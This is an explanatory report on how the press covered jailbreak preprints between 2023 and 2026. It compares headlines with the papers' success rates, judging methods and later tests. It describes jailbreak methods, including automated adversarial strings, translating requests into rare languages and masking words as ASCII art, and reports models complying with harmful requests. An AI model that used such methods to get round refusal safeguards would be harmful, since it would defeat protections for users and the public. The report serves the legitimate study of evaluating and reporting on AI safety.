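# Press coverage of jailbreak preprints before peer review, 2023 to 2026

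## Jailbreak papers, preprints and how they reach the news

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers look for jailbreaks to learn how dependable that training is. Since 2023 they have steadily published papers on the subject, usually as preprints, which are made public before peer review. Many reached the news before any reviewer had judged them. A short news story rarely has space for the details a jailbreak result depends on, such as which version of the model the researchers attacked or how many tries they allowed themselves.

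### Refusals, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. After this stage, the model will continue almost any text a user gives it, including dangerous requests. Developers then add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. They show it examples of refusals, reward it for answers that human raters or another model prefer, and often train it on known attacks. The model learns a tendency to refuse, but it keeps most of what it learned earlier, and an unusually worded request may fall outside the cases from which it learned to refuse.

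Many companies also use separate filters to screen a model's questions and answers. Researchers often access a model through a programming interface, where the filters may differ from those in the consumer product, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack obtained an answer counted as harmful:

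attack success rate = (requests with at least one answer judged harmful) ÷ (requests tested)

The words "at least one" make the success rate depend on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries per request before the attack counts as failed. A bigger budget can only raise the rate, and in papers from 2024 it rises steeply. The word "judged" means the rate also depends on the judge, which is the person, word list or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success.

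In a hypothetical test, researchers send 50 harmful requests, with one try each, to a stated version of the model under attack. The model plainly refuses 20 and writes something else for the other 30. The researchers then score the same replies in three ways. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" finds none in those 30 and counts them all as successes, for a rate of 60 percent. A second language model, instructed to check whether each reply really helps with the request, rejects 18 that wander off the subject or are no more detailed than an encyclopedia entry, which leaves 12, or 24 percent. An expert reads those 12 and finds that only 5 would work in practice, or 10 percent.

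A paper could honestly report any of the three figures. The word list measures how often the model fails to refuse, and the expert measures how often an attacker would get something usable. A newspaper reader who sees "works 60 percent of the time" will probably assume something closer to the expert's standard.

Interpreting any such rate also requires a baseline and attention to sample size. The baseline is how often the target model answers the same requests with no attack. If it answers 4 of the 50 when a user simply asks, only the remaining successes can be attributed to the attack. As for sample size, 12 successes in 50 requests would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent, even if the requests were a random draw from everything a malicious user might ask, which they seldom are.

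### Posting first, review later

Preprint servers such as arXiv, where most computing papers appear, do little checking. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of preprinting in computing, reports that they screen for problems such as plagiarism and typically post a paper within a few days. Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication, comes later and in this field happens mainly at conferences. Authors submit by a fixed deadline, a program committee assigns each paper to several reviewers, the authors respond to the reviews, and the committee accepts or rejects the paper. At large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, the decision comes roughly four months after the deadline, and the conference two or three months after that. Authors usually submit a rejected paper to another conference, where review starts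 over. Reviewers assess whether the work is new and whether the experiments support the claims, but they do not normally run the attack again.

One well-known jailbreak paper, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took about nine months to go from preprint to publication. Andriushchenko and Flammarion posted it in July 2024 and presented it on December 15 at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference. ICLR published it in spring 2025.

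Zhou and colleagues asked 15 people working in AI and human-computer interaction, most of them academics, why researchers post papers before peer review. Thirteen mentioned visibility, since a paper released alongside all the others from a conference easily goes unread. Nine described early posting as a norm of the field. Many wanted a date stamp on their idea. One recalled two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart, and another feared that somebody else would publish first during the year or more it could take to get a paper accepted. Seven complained of slow review. One participant, who works on language processing, said that the field's main conference had recently dropped a rule requiring two months of anonymity before submission, during which preprints and tweets were not allowed.

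Jailbreak researchers have particular reason to publish quickly because companies patch and replace their models every few months. A result that spends nine months in review may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses.

In the same interviews, however, ten of the 15 interviewees worried about quality control on preprint servers, and one spoke of "a lot of overclaiming". Zhou and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 77 percent of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue. A reporter who reads a paper on the day it is posted has no sure way to tell whether it will be one of them.

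### What research on preprints in the news has found

Research on news coverage of preprints developed around COVID-19, and much of it comes from one circle of researchers. Alice Fleerackers, who began this work as a doctoral student at Simon Fraser University in Canada, is a frequent coauthor. None of the studies described here covers jailbreak papers, and few include computer science.

The broadest study is *Unreviewed science in the news* (Fleerackers, Shores and colleagues, 2024), which compares 11,538 preprints covered by 94 English-language outlets between 2014 and 2021 with 397,446 peer-reviewed articles. Coverage of preprints grew slowly before the pandemic and then rose sharply. The rise came from COVID-19 papers alone; coverage of other topics changed little or not at all, according to the abstract of the version posted in 2023. The sample came from four servers, including arXiv,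 so it can include computing papers. But arXiv also holds papers in physics, mathematics and other fields, and the study mainly compares COVID-19 with all other subjects combined.

Preprints made up a small part of the news even at the height of the pandemic. *Preprints in the German news media* found 1,006 stories about preprints among the 390,942 that seven German outlets published between 2018 and 2021, or about one in 390. *Making science public*, a review of how journalists use openly available research, cites a study in which the five most covered COVID-19 papers had all passed peer review.

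*Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) covers a period more relevant to jailbreak papers, extending the count to the end of 2023, with 61,115 mentions of 21,490 preprints in 92 outlets. In January 2021, preprints accounted for 4.5 percent of the outlets' mentions of research, compared with 2.4 percent expected from the pre-pandemic trend. By the end of 2023, their share had fallen to 2.1 percent, compared with an expected 3.5 percent. The number of preprint mentions had fallen to 68 percent below trend.

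Alperin and colleagues read the fall as a sign that journalists had grown more careful. That may be right, but mentions of peer-reviewed papers also ended 35 percent below their trend, so part of the drop could reflect less science news in general. Mentions of arXiv preprints exactly matched the old trend, while those from bioRxiv and medRxiv, the two main biomedical servers, were 77 percent down. The arXiv estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 24 percentage points, and Alperin and colleagues do not separate computing from the server's other fields. Still, there is no sign that newsrooms applied any caution they learned from COVID-19 to arXiv, where jailbreak papers appear.

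The best-known figure for how often news stories tell readers that a paper is unreviewed comes from a study of COVID-19 coverage. Times Higher Education's *Journalists ‘gloss over’ preprints’ unreliability* (2021) describes the study, in which Fleerackers and colleagues examined 457 stories in 15 outlets about 100 COVID-19 preprints from the first four months of 2020. About three in five stories said that the work was a preprint, preliminary, unreviewed or unverified. The researchers called the result encouraging because earlier work on health news had found such a warning in only one story in five.

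*News media outlets vary widely in how they cover preprint studies*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that Wired and Medscape, a medical news site, usually flagged a paper's status, while The New York Times did so in fewer than half of its stories. All the papers came from medRxiv and bioRxiv, so the three-in-five figure doesn't cover computer science. It also dates from a time when newsrooms were sending reporters from every beat to cover the virus. John Inglis, who co-founded both servers, told The Journalist's Resource in early 2021 that practice had already improved.

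In *Science in motion*, Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues (2022) asked 19 journalists how they find and check preprints. The journalists covered health and science for outlets including The Guardian, Wired and Popular Science. Some searched preprint servers themselves. Others heard of preprints through press releases or from the authors, but tended to trust those sources less. One explained that such material can be "a little bit promotional". To check a paper, they read its methods critically, compared its findings with other work and sent it to outside scientists, a step one called "my own peer review". Several admitted that they also relied partly on gut feeling. Many said they lacked the time or expertise to check preprints properly, including some with advanced science degrees.

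Most of the journalists also thought it important to say that a preprint is unreviewed. Fleerackers (2023) concludes in a doctoral thesis, *Unreviewed Science in the News*, that in practice they do so inconsistently, and often describe a preprint only as "research" or "data", or just link to it.

One journalist in the 2022 interviews said the basic decision was whether readers need the story now or can wait six to eight weeks for peer review. The wait for a machine-learning paper is several times longer, so holding the story is much less attractive. Unlike a health reporter, a technology reporter can check the claim by trying the attack on a chatbot. But a few tries on the version running that day are weak evidence of a rate that the researchers measured over many requests, perhaps on an older model.

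Studies of AI news in general give some reason to expect that reporters will repeat a paper's own figures. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, summarizes research finding that AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and take claims at face value. In British coverage that researchers examined in 2018, nearly 60 percent of articles focused on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and industry supplied a third of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. Jailbreak stories differ in tone because they report a product's failure, and those studies do not establish whether reporters question alarming numbers any more than flattering ones.

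### Whether a "not peer reviewed" label helps

Some preprint servers have tried to warn journalists. In a notice on COVID-19 papers, arXiv tells news media not to report them as established information without consulting several experts. medRxiv put a similar reminder at the top of its search page during the pandemic, though Nieman Lab noted that publications did not always follow it.

Jailbreak papers on arXiv carry no notice warning reporters that they may not have been peer reviewed. For example, the page for *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (Hajizadeh, July 2026) gives the title, author, submission date and abstract, but no such warning. Many jailbreak papers do open with a warning, but it concerns offensive text in the examples. Journalists therefore decide for themselves whether to mention peer review.

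Telling readers that a paper is a preprint may do little to change how credible they find it. In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) ran five experiments in which people rated the credibility of research findings, mostly from psychology, on a seven-point scale. In the first two, one group read that the findings came from preprints and the other that they came from peer-reviewed articles, with no explanation of either term. The preprint group's ratings were only slightly lower, at 4.09 against 4.24 among 204 people in Germany and 4.58 against 4.73 among 466 in the United States.

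An explanation of peer review changed that. Among 113 German students who read a paragraph on how review works, preprints scored 3.67 and reviewed articles 4.15. The fifth experiment, with 727 Americans, shortened the explanation to three sentences. Reviewed findings scored 4.65, while preprints scored 4.39 when the explanation seemed to come from the authors and 4.31 when it seemed to come from somebody else. To the researchers' surprise, a statement that preprints are not peer reviewed did nearly as much, with a score of 4.42. These shifts are small, and they come from people who had passed a test of whether they had read the text, so the effect on people who skim the news is presumably smaller.

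Experiments with realistic news stories have found even weaker effects. Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2023) gave US adults an article about a COVID-19 vaccine preprint in April 2021. They varied whether it mentioned that the paper had not been peer reviewed and whether it hedged the scientific claims. Mentioning the lack of peer review had no effect on readers' trust or their attitude to the vaccine. Hedging, which included explicit statements of what remained uncertain, lowered the ratings.

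Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, then tested a fuller preprint notice and a milder kind of hedging, limited to words such as "may" and "could", on 837 students and 431 other adults. Readers spotted the notice, but neither it nor the hedging directly affected their trust in the article or the scientists, or their intention to get a booster shot. The same group ran a further experiment, whose abstract Price (2025) reproduced for librarians in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, and again found no overall effect. Among readers who spotted the label, however, it made the reporting and the scientists look more credible, perhaps because candor makes a good impression. That runs counter to the aim of a journalist who adds the label to encourage caution.

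Part of the trouble is that many readers don't know what "preprint" means. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) collected 1,702 definitions of the word from people who had just read a news story about one. They counted a definition as accurate if it said that the paper had not passed peer review, that it was publicly available, or that no journal had published it yet. Only 18.7 percent of the definitions met even this generous standard (27.8 percent among students and 9.7 percent in the general population). Some participants thought a preprint was a reprint, a news story that had not yet been proofread, or plagiarism. Some had read a version of the story that explained the term, which helped the students but made no measurable difference to anyone else. In *It's like a trailer for a movie*, a plain-language summary of the study, Fleerackers and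 Ratcliff report that more than three-quarters of the people who saw an explanation still could not define the word.

These experiments dealt with COVID-19 or psychology, and readers might respond differently to a story about chatbots. But they suggest that a "not peer reviewed" label protects readers less than its advocates hope, and that telling readers what is uncertain has a better chance of changing what they believe. For a jailbreak story, that would mean naming the target model, the judge and the attempt budget. A story can include or omit these details whether or not it carries the label.

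### A common record for each case

To compare a headline with a paper, and both with later evidence, each case from 2023 onward has the same nine entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date posted | The day the paper first became public |
| First coverage | The date of the earliest known news story |
| Release route | How the paper reached reporters: they found it on a server, its authors promoted it, or a company or university announced it |
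| Headline claim | The one result that the story's title or opening gives its readers |
| Review status in the story | Whether the story said that the work was unreviewed |
| Conditions left out | Anything the result depends on that the headline omitted, such as the target model's version, the judge or the attempt budget |
| Review outcome | Acceptance at a conference, workshop or journal, with its date, or none known |
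| Later test | Any later measurement of the same claim, and its result |
| Verdict | Stood, qualified, contradicted or untested |

The verdict applies to the headline claim. Suppose a headline about the invented test with 50 requests says that the attack beats a certain chatbot 60 percent of the time. The claim stood if a later test found about the same rate and the headline left out no condition that changes its meaning. It is qualified if the 60 percent holds up only with a word list as judge and the headline did not say so. It is contradicted if a later team got 15 percent on the same version of the model, with the same judge and the same number of tries. It is untested if no later test of it has turned up, however many conditions the headline left out.

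Conference reviewers seldom repeat a paper's experiments, so acceptance does not count as a later test. An old attack's failure on a new model does not contradict the original paper, because the developer may have trained the new model against that specific attack, perhaps after reading about it in the news. The failure does matter for present-tense headlines about "AI chatbots" in general, which readers still find long after the company has withdrawn the model that the researchers tested.

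## 2023: automated attack strings and rarely spoken languages

### The July 2023 attack strings

On July 27, 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the preprint *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Most earlier jailbreaks came from people trying different wordings by hand. The researchers instead used a program to search for strings of characters, mostly meaningless to a human reader, that get a model to comply with a harmful request when a user adds them to it.

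The New York Times published its story online the same day and in print on July 28. The newspaper almost certainly had the paper before its release, because Metz's story (2023) already included interviews with the researchers, photographs of four of them and replies from three companies. Fast Company Middle East credits Wired with the first report, but Wired can't have published more than a few hours before the Times.

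The researchers and their institutions also promoted the work, putting up a public website for the paper and releasing their code. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* mentions "a high success rate" without giving a figure. The Center for AI Safety used stronger language in *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, telling subscribers that safety controls were "almost useless" against the attack. In the university's announcement, Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said that the direct harm from getting a chatbot to produce objectionable text "may not be especially severe" for the moment, and that the worry was about future systems that act without supervision. The Times story includes no similar reassurance.

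The Times reported that "anyone" could get around the safety measures of "any of the leading chatbots" and obtain nearly unlimited harmful information. Metz gave no success rates or model versions, and he called the work a "report" and a "research paper" without mentioning peer review. But he did consult outsiders. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer", and Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said it showed how brittle the defenses were. Metz also explained that the companies could block the particular strings in the paper, but that nobody knew how to block all such strings.

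None of the companies disputed the result. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was looking for ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI said it appreciated the researchers' disclosure earlier that week and was working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built important guardrails into its chatbot, Bard, and would keep improving them. The companies also took preliminary measures against the attack, according to the Center for AI Safety.

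Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, independently tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT almost immediately, on July 27, and reported that it worked exactly as described. The test confirmed that the attack could work on ChatGPT but did not measure how often it would.

Other outlets varied in how much they claimed. Popular Science used "could" in its headline, *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT*. The full headline of TechRadar's *Researchers prove ChatGPT and other big bots can* adds "and will - go to the dark side". Fast Company Middle East described a formula for jailbreaking "essentially the entire class" of large language models. A security expert's blog post, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier, 2023), gave separate rates for several models, including 2.1 percent for Claude 2.

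### What "universal and transferable" meant

"Universal" in the paper's title means that one string works for many requests. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, a single string got answers to 98 of 100 requests not used to build it. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, another string worked for 84 of 100. The researchers built each string on the same model they then attacked.

"Transferable" means that a string built on one model also works on another. Transferability was the newsworthy part because the researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, Bard or Claude. They tested strings built on open models with 388 further requests, and the results depended heavily on the target model.

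| Target model | No attack | Best short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column assumes an attacker who tries three short strings and a longer one that combines them, and who needs only one to work. The attacker got even more attempts against PaLM-2, the Google model then behind Bard, because the researchers looked at eight answers and counted a success if any of them complied. An answer complied if it made a reasonable attempt at the request, even if it would not have helped a criminal. Deciding this sometimes took human judgment.

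The paper also reports different success rates in its text and its table. The text gives 53.6 percent for GPT-4 and 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5, while the table gives 46.9 and 86.6 percent. Only the higher GPT-4 figure, which Schneier quoted, would let a reporter write that the attack beat GPT-4 more than half the time.

The Times's account fits Claude 2 least well. The strings got only about eight of the 388 requests past it. The paper does show Claude 2 producing harmful content, but only after the researchers had prepared the conversation by hand, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

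Zou and colleagues wrote that newer models seemed to resist the attacks better, but that the comparison might be misleading. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so strings built on Vicuna might work unusually well against OpenAI's models. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that its programming interface lacked, which might have lowered the success rate. The researchers had warned the companies, so they expected the examples printed in their paper to stop working.

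### Later evidence on transfer

No record has turned up of a conference or journal accepting the paper. Nearly three years later, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) still cited it as an arXiv preprint, while citing the conference versions of several related papers. This is weak evidence, since researchers often reuse old references. The paper had great influence as a preprint. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a retrospective by Zou, Wang and colleagues on the website of the security company Gray Swan, credits it with "sparking a gold rush of research". Other teams also adopted AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that the researchers had generated with a language model for their tests.

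Later researchers disagree about how well such strings transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in the peer-reviewed *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, found that transferred strings failed on many of the models they tested, and that open models trained on human preferences between answers, a common part of refusal training, resisted them extremely well. The 2024 workshop paper *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that such strings are inherently universal and transferable, even when researchers build them on one model for one request.

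The choice of target model could explain much of this disagreement, since the original rates already ranged from 2 to 87 percent. Neither paper is known to have repeated the July 2023 test on the same commercial models. However, the later work and Willison's trial both support the original finding that some strings carry over to some models. The Times's claim about "any" leading chatbot should have been limited to some models, so the verdict on that claim is "qualified".

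| Entry | Attack strings |
|---|---|
| Date posted | July 27, 2023 |
| First coverage | The New York Times, July 27, 2023 |
| Release route | Promotion by the authors and a university announcement |
| Headline claim | Anyone can get past the safety measures of any leading chatbot |
| Review status in the story | No mention |
| Conditions left out | Model versions, success rates, several strings per request, manual help with Claude 2 |
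| Review outcome | None known |
| Later test | One string worked on ChatGPT the same day; by 2025, transferred strings had failed on many other models |
| Verdict | Qualified |

### Requests in rarely spoken languages

Three researchers at Brown University released the second paper, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, on October 3, 2023, according to Slator's *Large Language Model Translation Safety*. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used ordinary machine translation to put harmful requests into other languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. Developers concentrate refusal training on English, so a model may learn to understand a low-resource language (one with little text available for training language models) without learning to refuse in it.

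The Brown team tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 520 AdvBench requests in 12 languages. People sorted the answers into three groups. They counted an answer as a success if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step toward it. They labeled an answer "unclear" if it was nonsense, misunderstood the request or only translated it.

| Language of the request | Success | Refusal | Unclear |
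|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.8% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Any of the four low-resource languages | 79.0% | – | – |

The other eight languages, which have more training text, each stayed below 15 percent. The 79 percent in the abstract is the success rate for an attacker who tries all four low-resource languages and needs only one to work. The abstract describes this result as equal to or better than the leading jailbreaks of the time, but translation got four tries in that comparison. The strongest rival the team tested, a popular jailbreak prompt, scored 56 percent with one try, slightly more than Zulu.

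### How the translation story spread

The earliest dated story from a large outlet seems to be New Scientist's. The aggregator Best of AI lists it as *GPT-4 gave advice on planning terrorist attacks when asked in Zulu* (2023), dated October 24, 2023, three weeks after the preprint. More coverage followed in early 2024. By then *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* was among the NeurIPS 2023 workshop papers, so not all of the later stories came before review.

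ITPro's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT* dates the paper to January 2024, about three months too late. Its headline says researchers "made the chatbot detail how to make explosives in Scots Gaelic". The article itself is much more careful, reporting that Zulu and Scots Gaelic worked nearly half the time, that many answers in Hmong and Guarani were incomprehensible, and that 79 percent was the combined rate for four languages. The headline is based on one example in the paper's appendix, which includes only the beginning of GPT-4's answer. ITPro asked OpenAI for comment but had no reply by publication.

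Other outlets reported the 79 percent figure without explaining that it combined results across languages. Tech.co ran the heading "ChatGPT Jailbreak Beats Safety Filters 79% Of The Time". The Decoder gave 79 percent for rare languages "such as Zulu or Scottish Gaelic", which a reader would naturally take as the rate for either one. Even a short article could have avoided this. Search Engine Journal printed the rate for every language, and DailyAI reported 43 percent for Scottish Gaelic and 53 percent for Zulu alongside the combined figure.

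The Register and BGR both tried the explosives request. The Register got an answer, which Tech.co treated as apparent confirmation of the research. But BGR's *ChatGPT ‘hack’ that used uncommon languages to get banned info* (2024) quotes the translated opening of that answer, and it is partly nonsense. BGR published its own attempt on January 31, 2024. ChatGPT had refused the request, and BGR concluded that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem.

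BGR's single attempt could not show whether OpenAI had made a change. GPT-4 had refused 45 percent of the Scots Gaelic requests in the original test, so one refusal was not surprising. It had answered this particular request for the Brown team, which makes a change more plausible, but BGR worded the request slightly differently and used the consumer product, where the filters may have differed.

### The Scots Gaelic answer in full

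Bowen, Emmons and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also tried the example. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024), they recall being excited by the reported 43 percent success rate for Scots Gaelic. When they gave GPT-4 the same request, the response began much like the one in the original paper, with a willing tone and numbered steps. The rest was so general that it could have described building almost anything, and it would have taught a would-be bomb-maker little or nothing.

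*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, describes the outputs as "generally vacuous or incoherent" and introduces StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how useful an answer is.

A model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer, because the shortage of training text that weakens its refusals in a language also weakens its answers. Meaning can also get lost when the request is translated into Scots Gaelic, when the model reads it, when the model writes its answer, and when that answer is translated back into English. The Brown team had seen GPT-4 sometimes repeat phrases endlessly, or explain what a computer virus was without helping to make one. At least once, it took a request for a computer script to mean a script for the theater. Even the successful answers were less detailed than those the popular English jailbreak prompt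 produced.

Souly and colleagues list the Brown paper among those that count any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. That is too harsh, since the Brown team excluded nonsense and mere translations from its success rate. The two groups actually differ in how much help an answer must give. A vague list of steps could pass the Brown rule, which required one step toward the goal, and still be worthless by the Berkeley standard. The Berkeley team also used examples and did not recount the 520 original answers, so it gives no corrected figure to replace the 43 percent.

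### 96.0 percent or 2.7 percent

Later work measured how much the choice of judge can change the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 AdvBench requests into the same four low-resource languages and tried them on three models, for a total of 150 cases. A request counted as a success if the attack worked in any of the four languages. There were 144 successes (96.0 percent) when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but only four (2.7 percent) when judged by a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

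The researchers then read one answer to each request from Vicuna-7B, one of the three models. In 31 of 50 cases, the model had only translated the request back into English, which the word search counts as a success. The choice of judging method made less difference for the 2023 attack strings, which scored 34 to 90 percent on the three models with the word search and 18 to 34 percent with the stricter judge.

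Nguyen and colleagues tested the open-weight models Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B rather than GPT-4, and they say they did not set out to reproduce the Brown paper's scores. Models this small probably handle Zulu or Hmong much worse than GPT-4 does. The Brown team's human judges would also have labeled a bare translation "unclear", so their method would probably have scored these answers well below 96.0 percent. The 2.7 percent figure may not be the true rate either, because the stricter judge was a different model from the one that StrongREJECT's developers had checked against human judges, and the study does not establish its accuracy.

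### The gap in safety training

The Brown team's main argument was that safety training had neglected most of the world's languages. The dispute over whether the answers were useful leaves much of that argument intact, because GPT-4 refused 99 percent of the harmful requests in English but only 17 percent in Zulu and 5 percent in Hmong. Yong and colleagues also point to two other teams that reported similar findings at about the same time, and estimate that 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages. Those speakers would be using chatbots with weaker safeguards even if no attacker used translation.

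The team called its work preliminary and told OpenAI about it before publication. It also asked for further tests with human translators, because it had not worked out how many of the unclear answers came from bad machine translation.

A later review supports the complaint about research priorities. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages. Even widely used languages other than English received little attention. Two of the Brown researchers took part in the review, so it is not independent of their earlier paper, but it draws on much more research.

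The Berkeley group's test contradicts ITPro's headline about explosives, although the unprinted part of the original answer may have been more specific. No one is known to have repeated the full test behind the 79 percent headline on the same version of GPT-4.

| Entry | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|
| Date posted | October 3, 2023 |
| First coverage | New Scientist, October 24, 2023, the earliest dated story known |
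| Release route | Unclear; no university announcement known |
| Headline claim | ITPro: GPT-4 detailed how to make explosives in Scots Gaelic. Tech.co: the jailbreak works 79 percent of the time |
| Review status in the story | No mention in ITPro |
| Conditions left out | ITPro: only the start of the answer was public. Tech.co: success in any of four languages |
| Review outcome | Workshop paper at NeurIPS 2023 |
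| Later test | The Berkeley group got a vague, useless answer to the explosives request; no repeat of the 79 percent test known |
| Verdict | Contradicted for the explosives claim; untested for the 79 percent |

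## February to April 2024: ASCII art and many-shot jailbreaking

Researchers at four American universities posted the jailbreak paper ArtPrompt on arXiv on February 19, 2024, and the earliest known story about it appeared 17 days later. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced its paper on many-shot jailbreaking on its website on April 2, and the press had covered it by that evening.

### What ArtPrompt measured

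In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests by drawing the most sensitive words as ASCII art, pictures built from keyboard characters. They tested five models with 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that the July 2023 paper introduced. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. The researchers also used a list of refusal phrases to count the answers that were not refusals.

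| Target model | Success, asked directly | Not refused, any font | Success, one font | Success, any font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version) | 0% | 92% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 0% | 98% | 16% | 32% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 6% | 100% | 60% | 76% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 68% | 14% | 20% |
| Average | 1% | 84% | 36% | 52% |

GPT-4 almost never refused, but fewer than a third of its answers got the top score for harm. A headline could accurately have reported 98, 32 or 16 percent for GPT-4, depending on the judge and the fonts. Because the test used only 50 requests, the 32 percent result is also compatible with a true rate between about 21 and 46 percent.

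The "any font" results depend on allowing more attempts. Jiang and colleagues call the attack efficient because it needs one round of contact with the model, but that round can include many versions of a request sent in parallel. In *ArtPerception*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) put ArtPrompt's maximum at 150 queries for a single successful jailbreak. They had a reason to stress the difference, since they were promoting a rival method that needs one query at the time of the attack, but the distinction between rounds and queries is fair.

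ArtPrompt averaged 52 percent, well ahead of the next best attack in the comparison, at 28 percent. But two other attacks did better on Llama 2, and DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, narrowly beat it on Gemini. Such rankings can change with the test setup. Nguyen and colleagues later reversed the order of DeepInception and another attack by changing only the number and arrangement of attempts.

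For the 2023 attack strings on GPT-3.5, the paper's table lists 54 percent of answers as extremely harmful but only 30 percent as not refused. If both figures describe the same answers, the phrase list must have flagged many harmful answers as refusals, so some figures in the "not refused" column may be too low.

### How a "silly trick" spread

Tom's Hardware had published *Researchers jailbreak AI chatbots with ASCII art* by March 7, when Slashdot (2024) reposted part of it for discussion under the same headline. No university announcement is known, so Tom's Hardware probably found the paper on arXiv or through social media. According to the article's subheading, ArtPrompt "bypassed safety measures in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Llama2". The article linked to the paper and described the method, but gave no success rates and did not mention peer review.

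It also said the researchers claimed that the attack remained practical against multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The researchers had not tested any such models. In the paper's limitations section, they only hypothesize that the attack would work on them and leave the question to further research. Slashdot's excerpt included the mistake.

Ars Technica covered the attack around March 16, almost four weeks after the preprint, under the headline "ASCII art elicits harmful responses from 5 major AI chatbots". Gruber (2024) linked to the story the next day on his technology blog, Daring Fireball, and called the attack "such a silly trick". A March 18 blog post with the same title as the Ars story called it "so much fun" and compared it to a magic spell. People could understand this jailbreak at a glance and enjoy repeating it, which was hardly true of the meaningless strings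 of July 2023.

Gruber's joke rested partly on a misunderstanding. He was impressed that the models were smart enough to read ASCII art and found it laughable that they fell for it, but in the paper's own reading test they mostly could not read it. GPT-4 did best, identifying only a quarter of single letters and digits and about 3 percent of sequences of two to four characters. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model works out the hidden word from the rest of the request. That would help explain why GPT-4 so often gave a willing answer that fell short of the top score, since a model that guesses the wrong word can end up answering a harmless request.

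The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to read ASCII art to see whether this would remove the weakness. Its reading accuracy rose from about 10 to 72 percent, while the attack's success rate fell from 72 to 64 percent. On 50 requests, that drop is a difference of four answers, too few to show that better reading helps. Using software to reword each request before it reached the model lowered the success rate more, from 52 to 39 percent on average and from 52 to 8 percent on Claude 2.

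Some readers expressed more skepticism than the reporters did. One commenter at Tom's Hardware bet that the bomb-making advice was "hallucinatory garbage". The paper's opening figure shows only the first few words of the answer, which is too little to tell whether the commenter was right.

### ASCII art on newer models

The paper passed peer review within six months. Jiang and colleagues published it in August 2024 at a leading conference on language processing, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

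Later tests suggest that ASCII-art attacks also worked on newer models than those in the headlines. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) compared 11 attacks using requests for malicious software. ArtPrompt had the second-highest average score on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. It came fifth on a version of GPT-4o and seventh on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Yang and colleagues report that their version of the ASCII-art attack also worked on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3.

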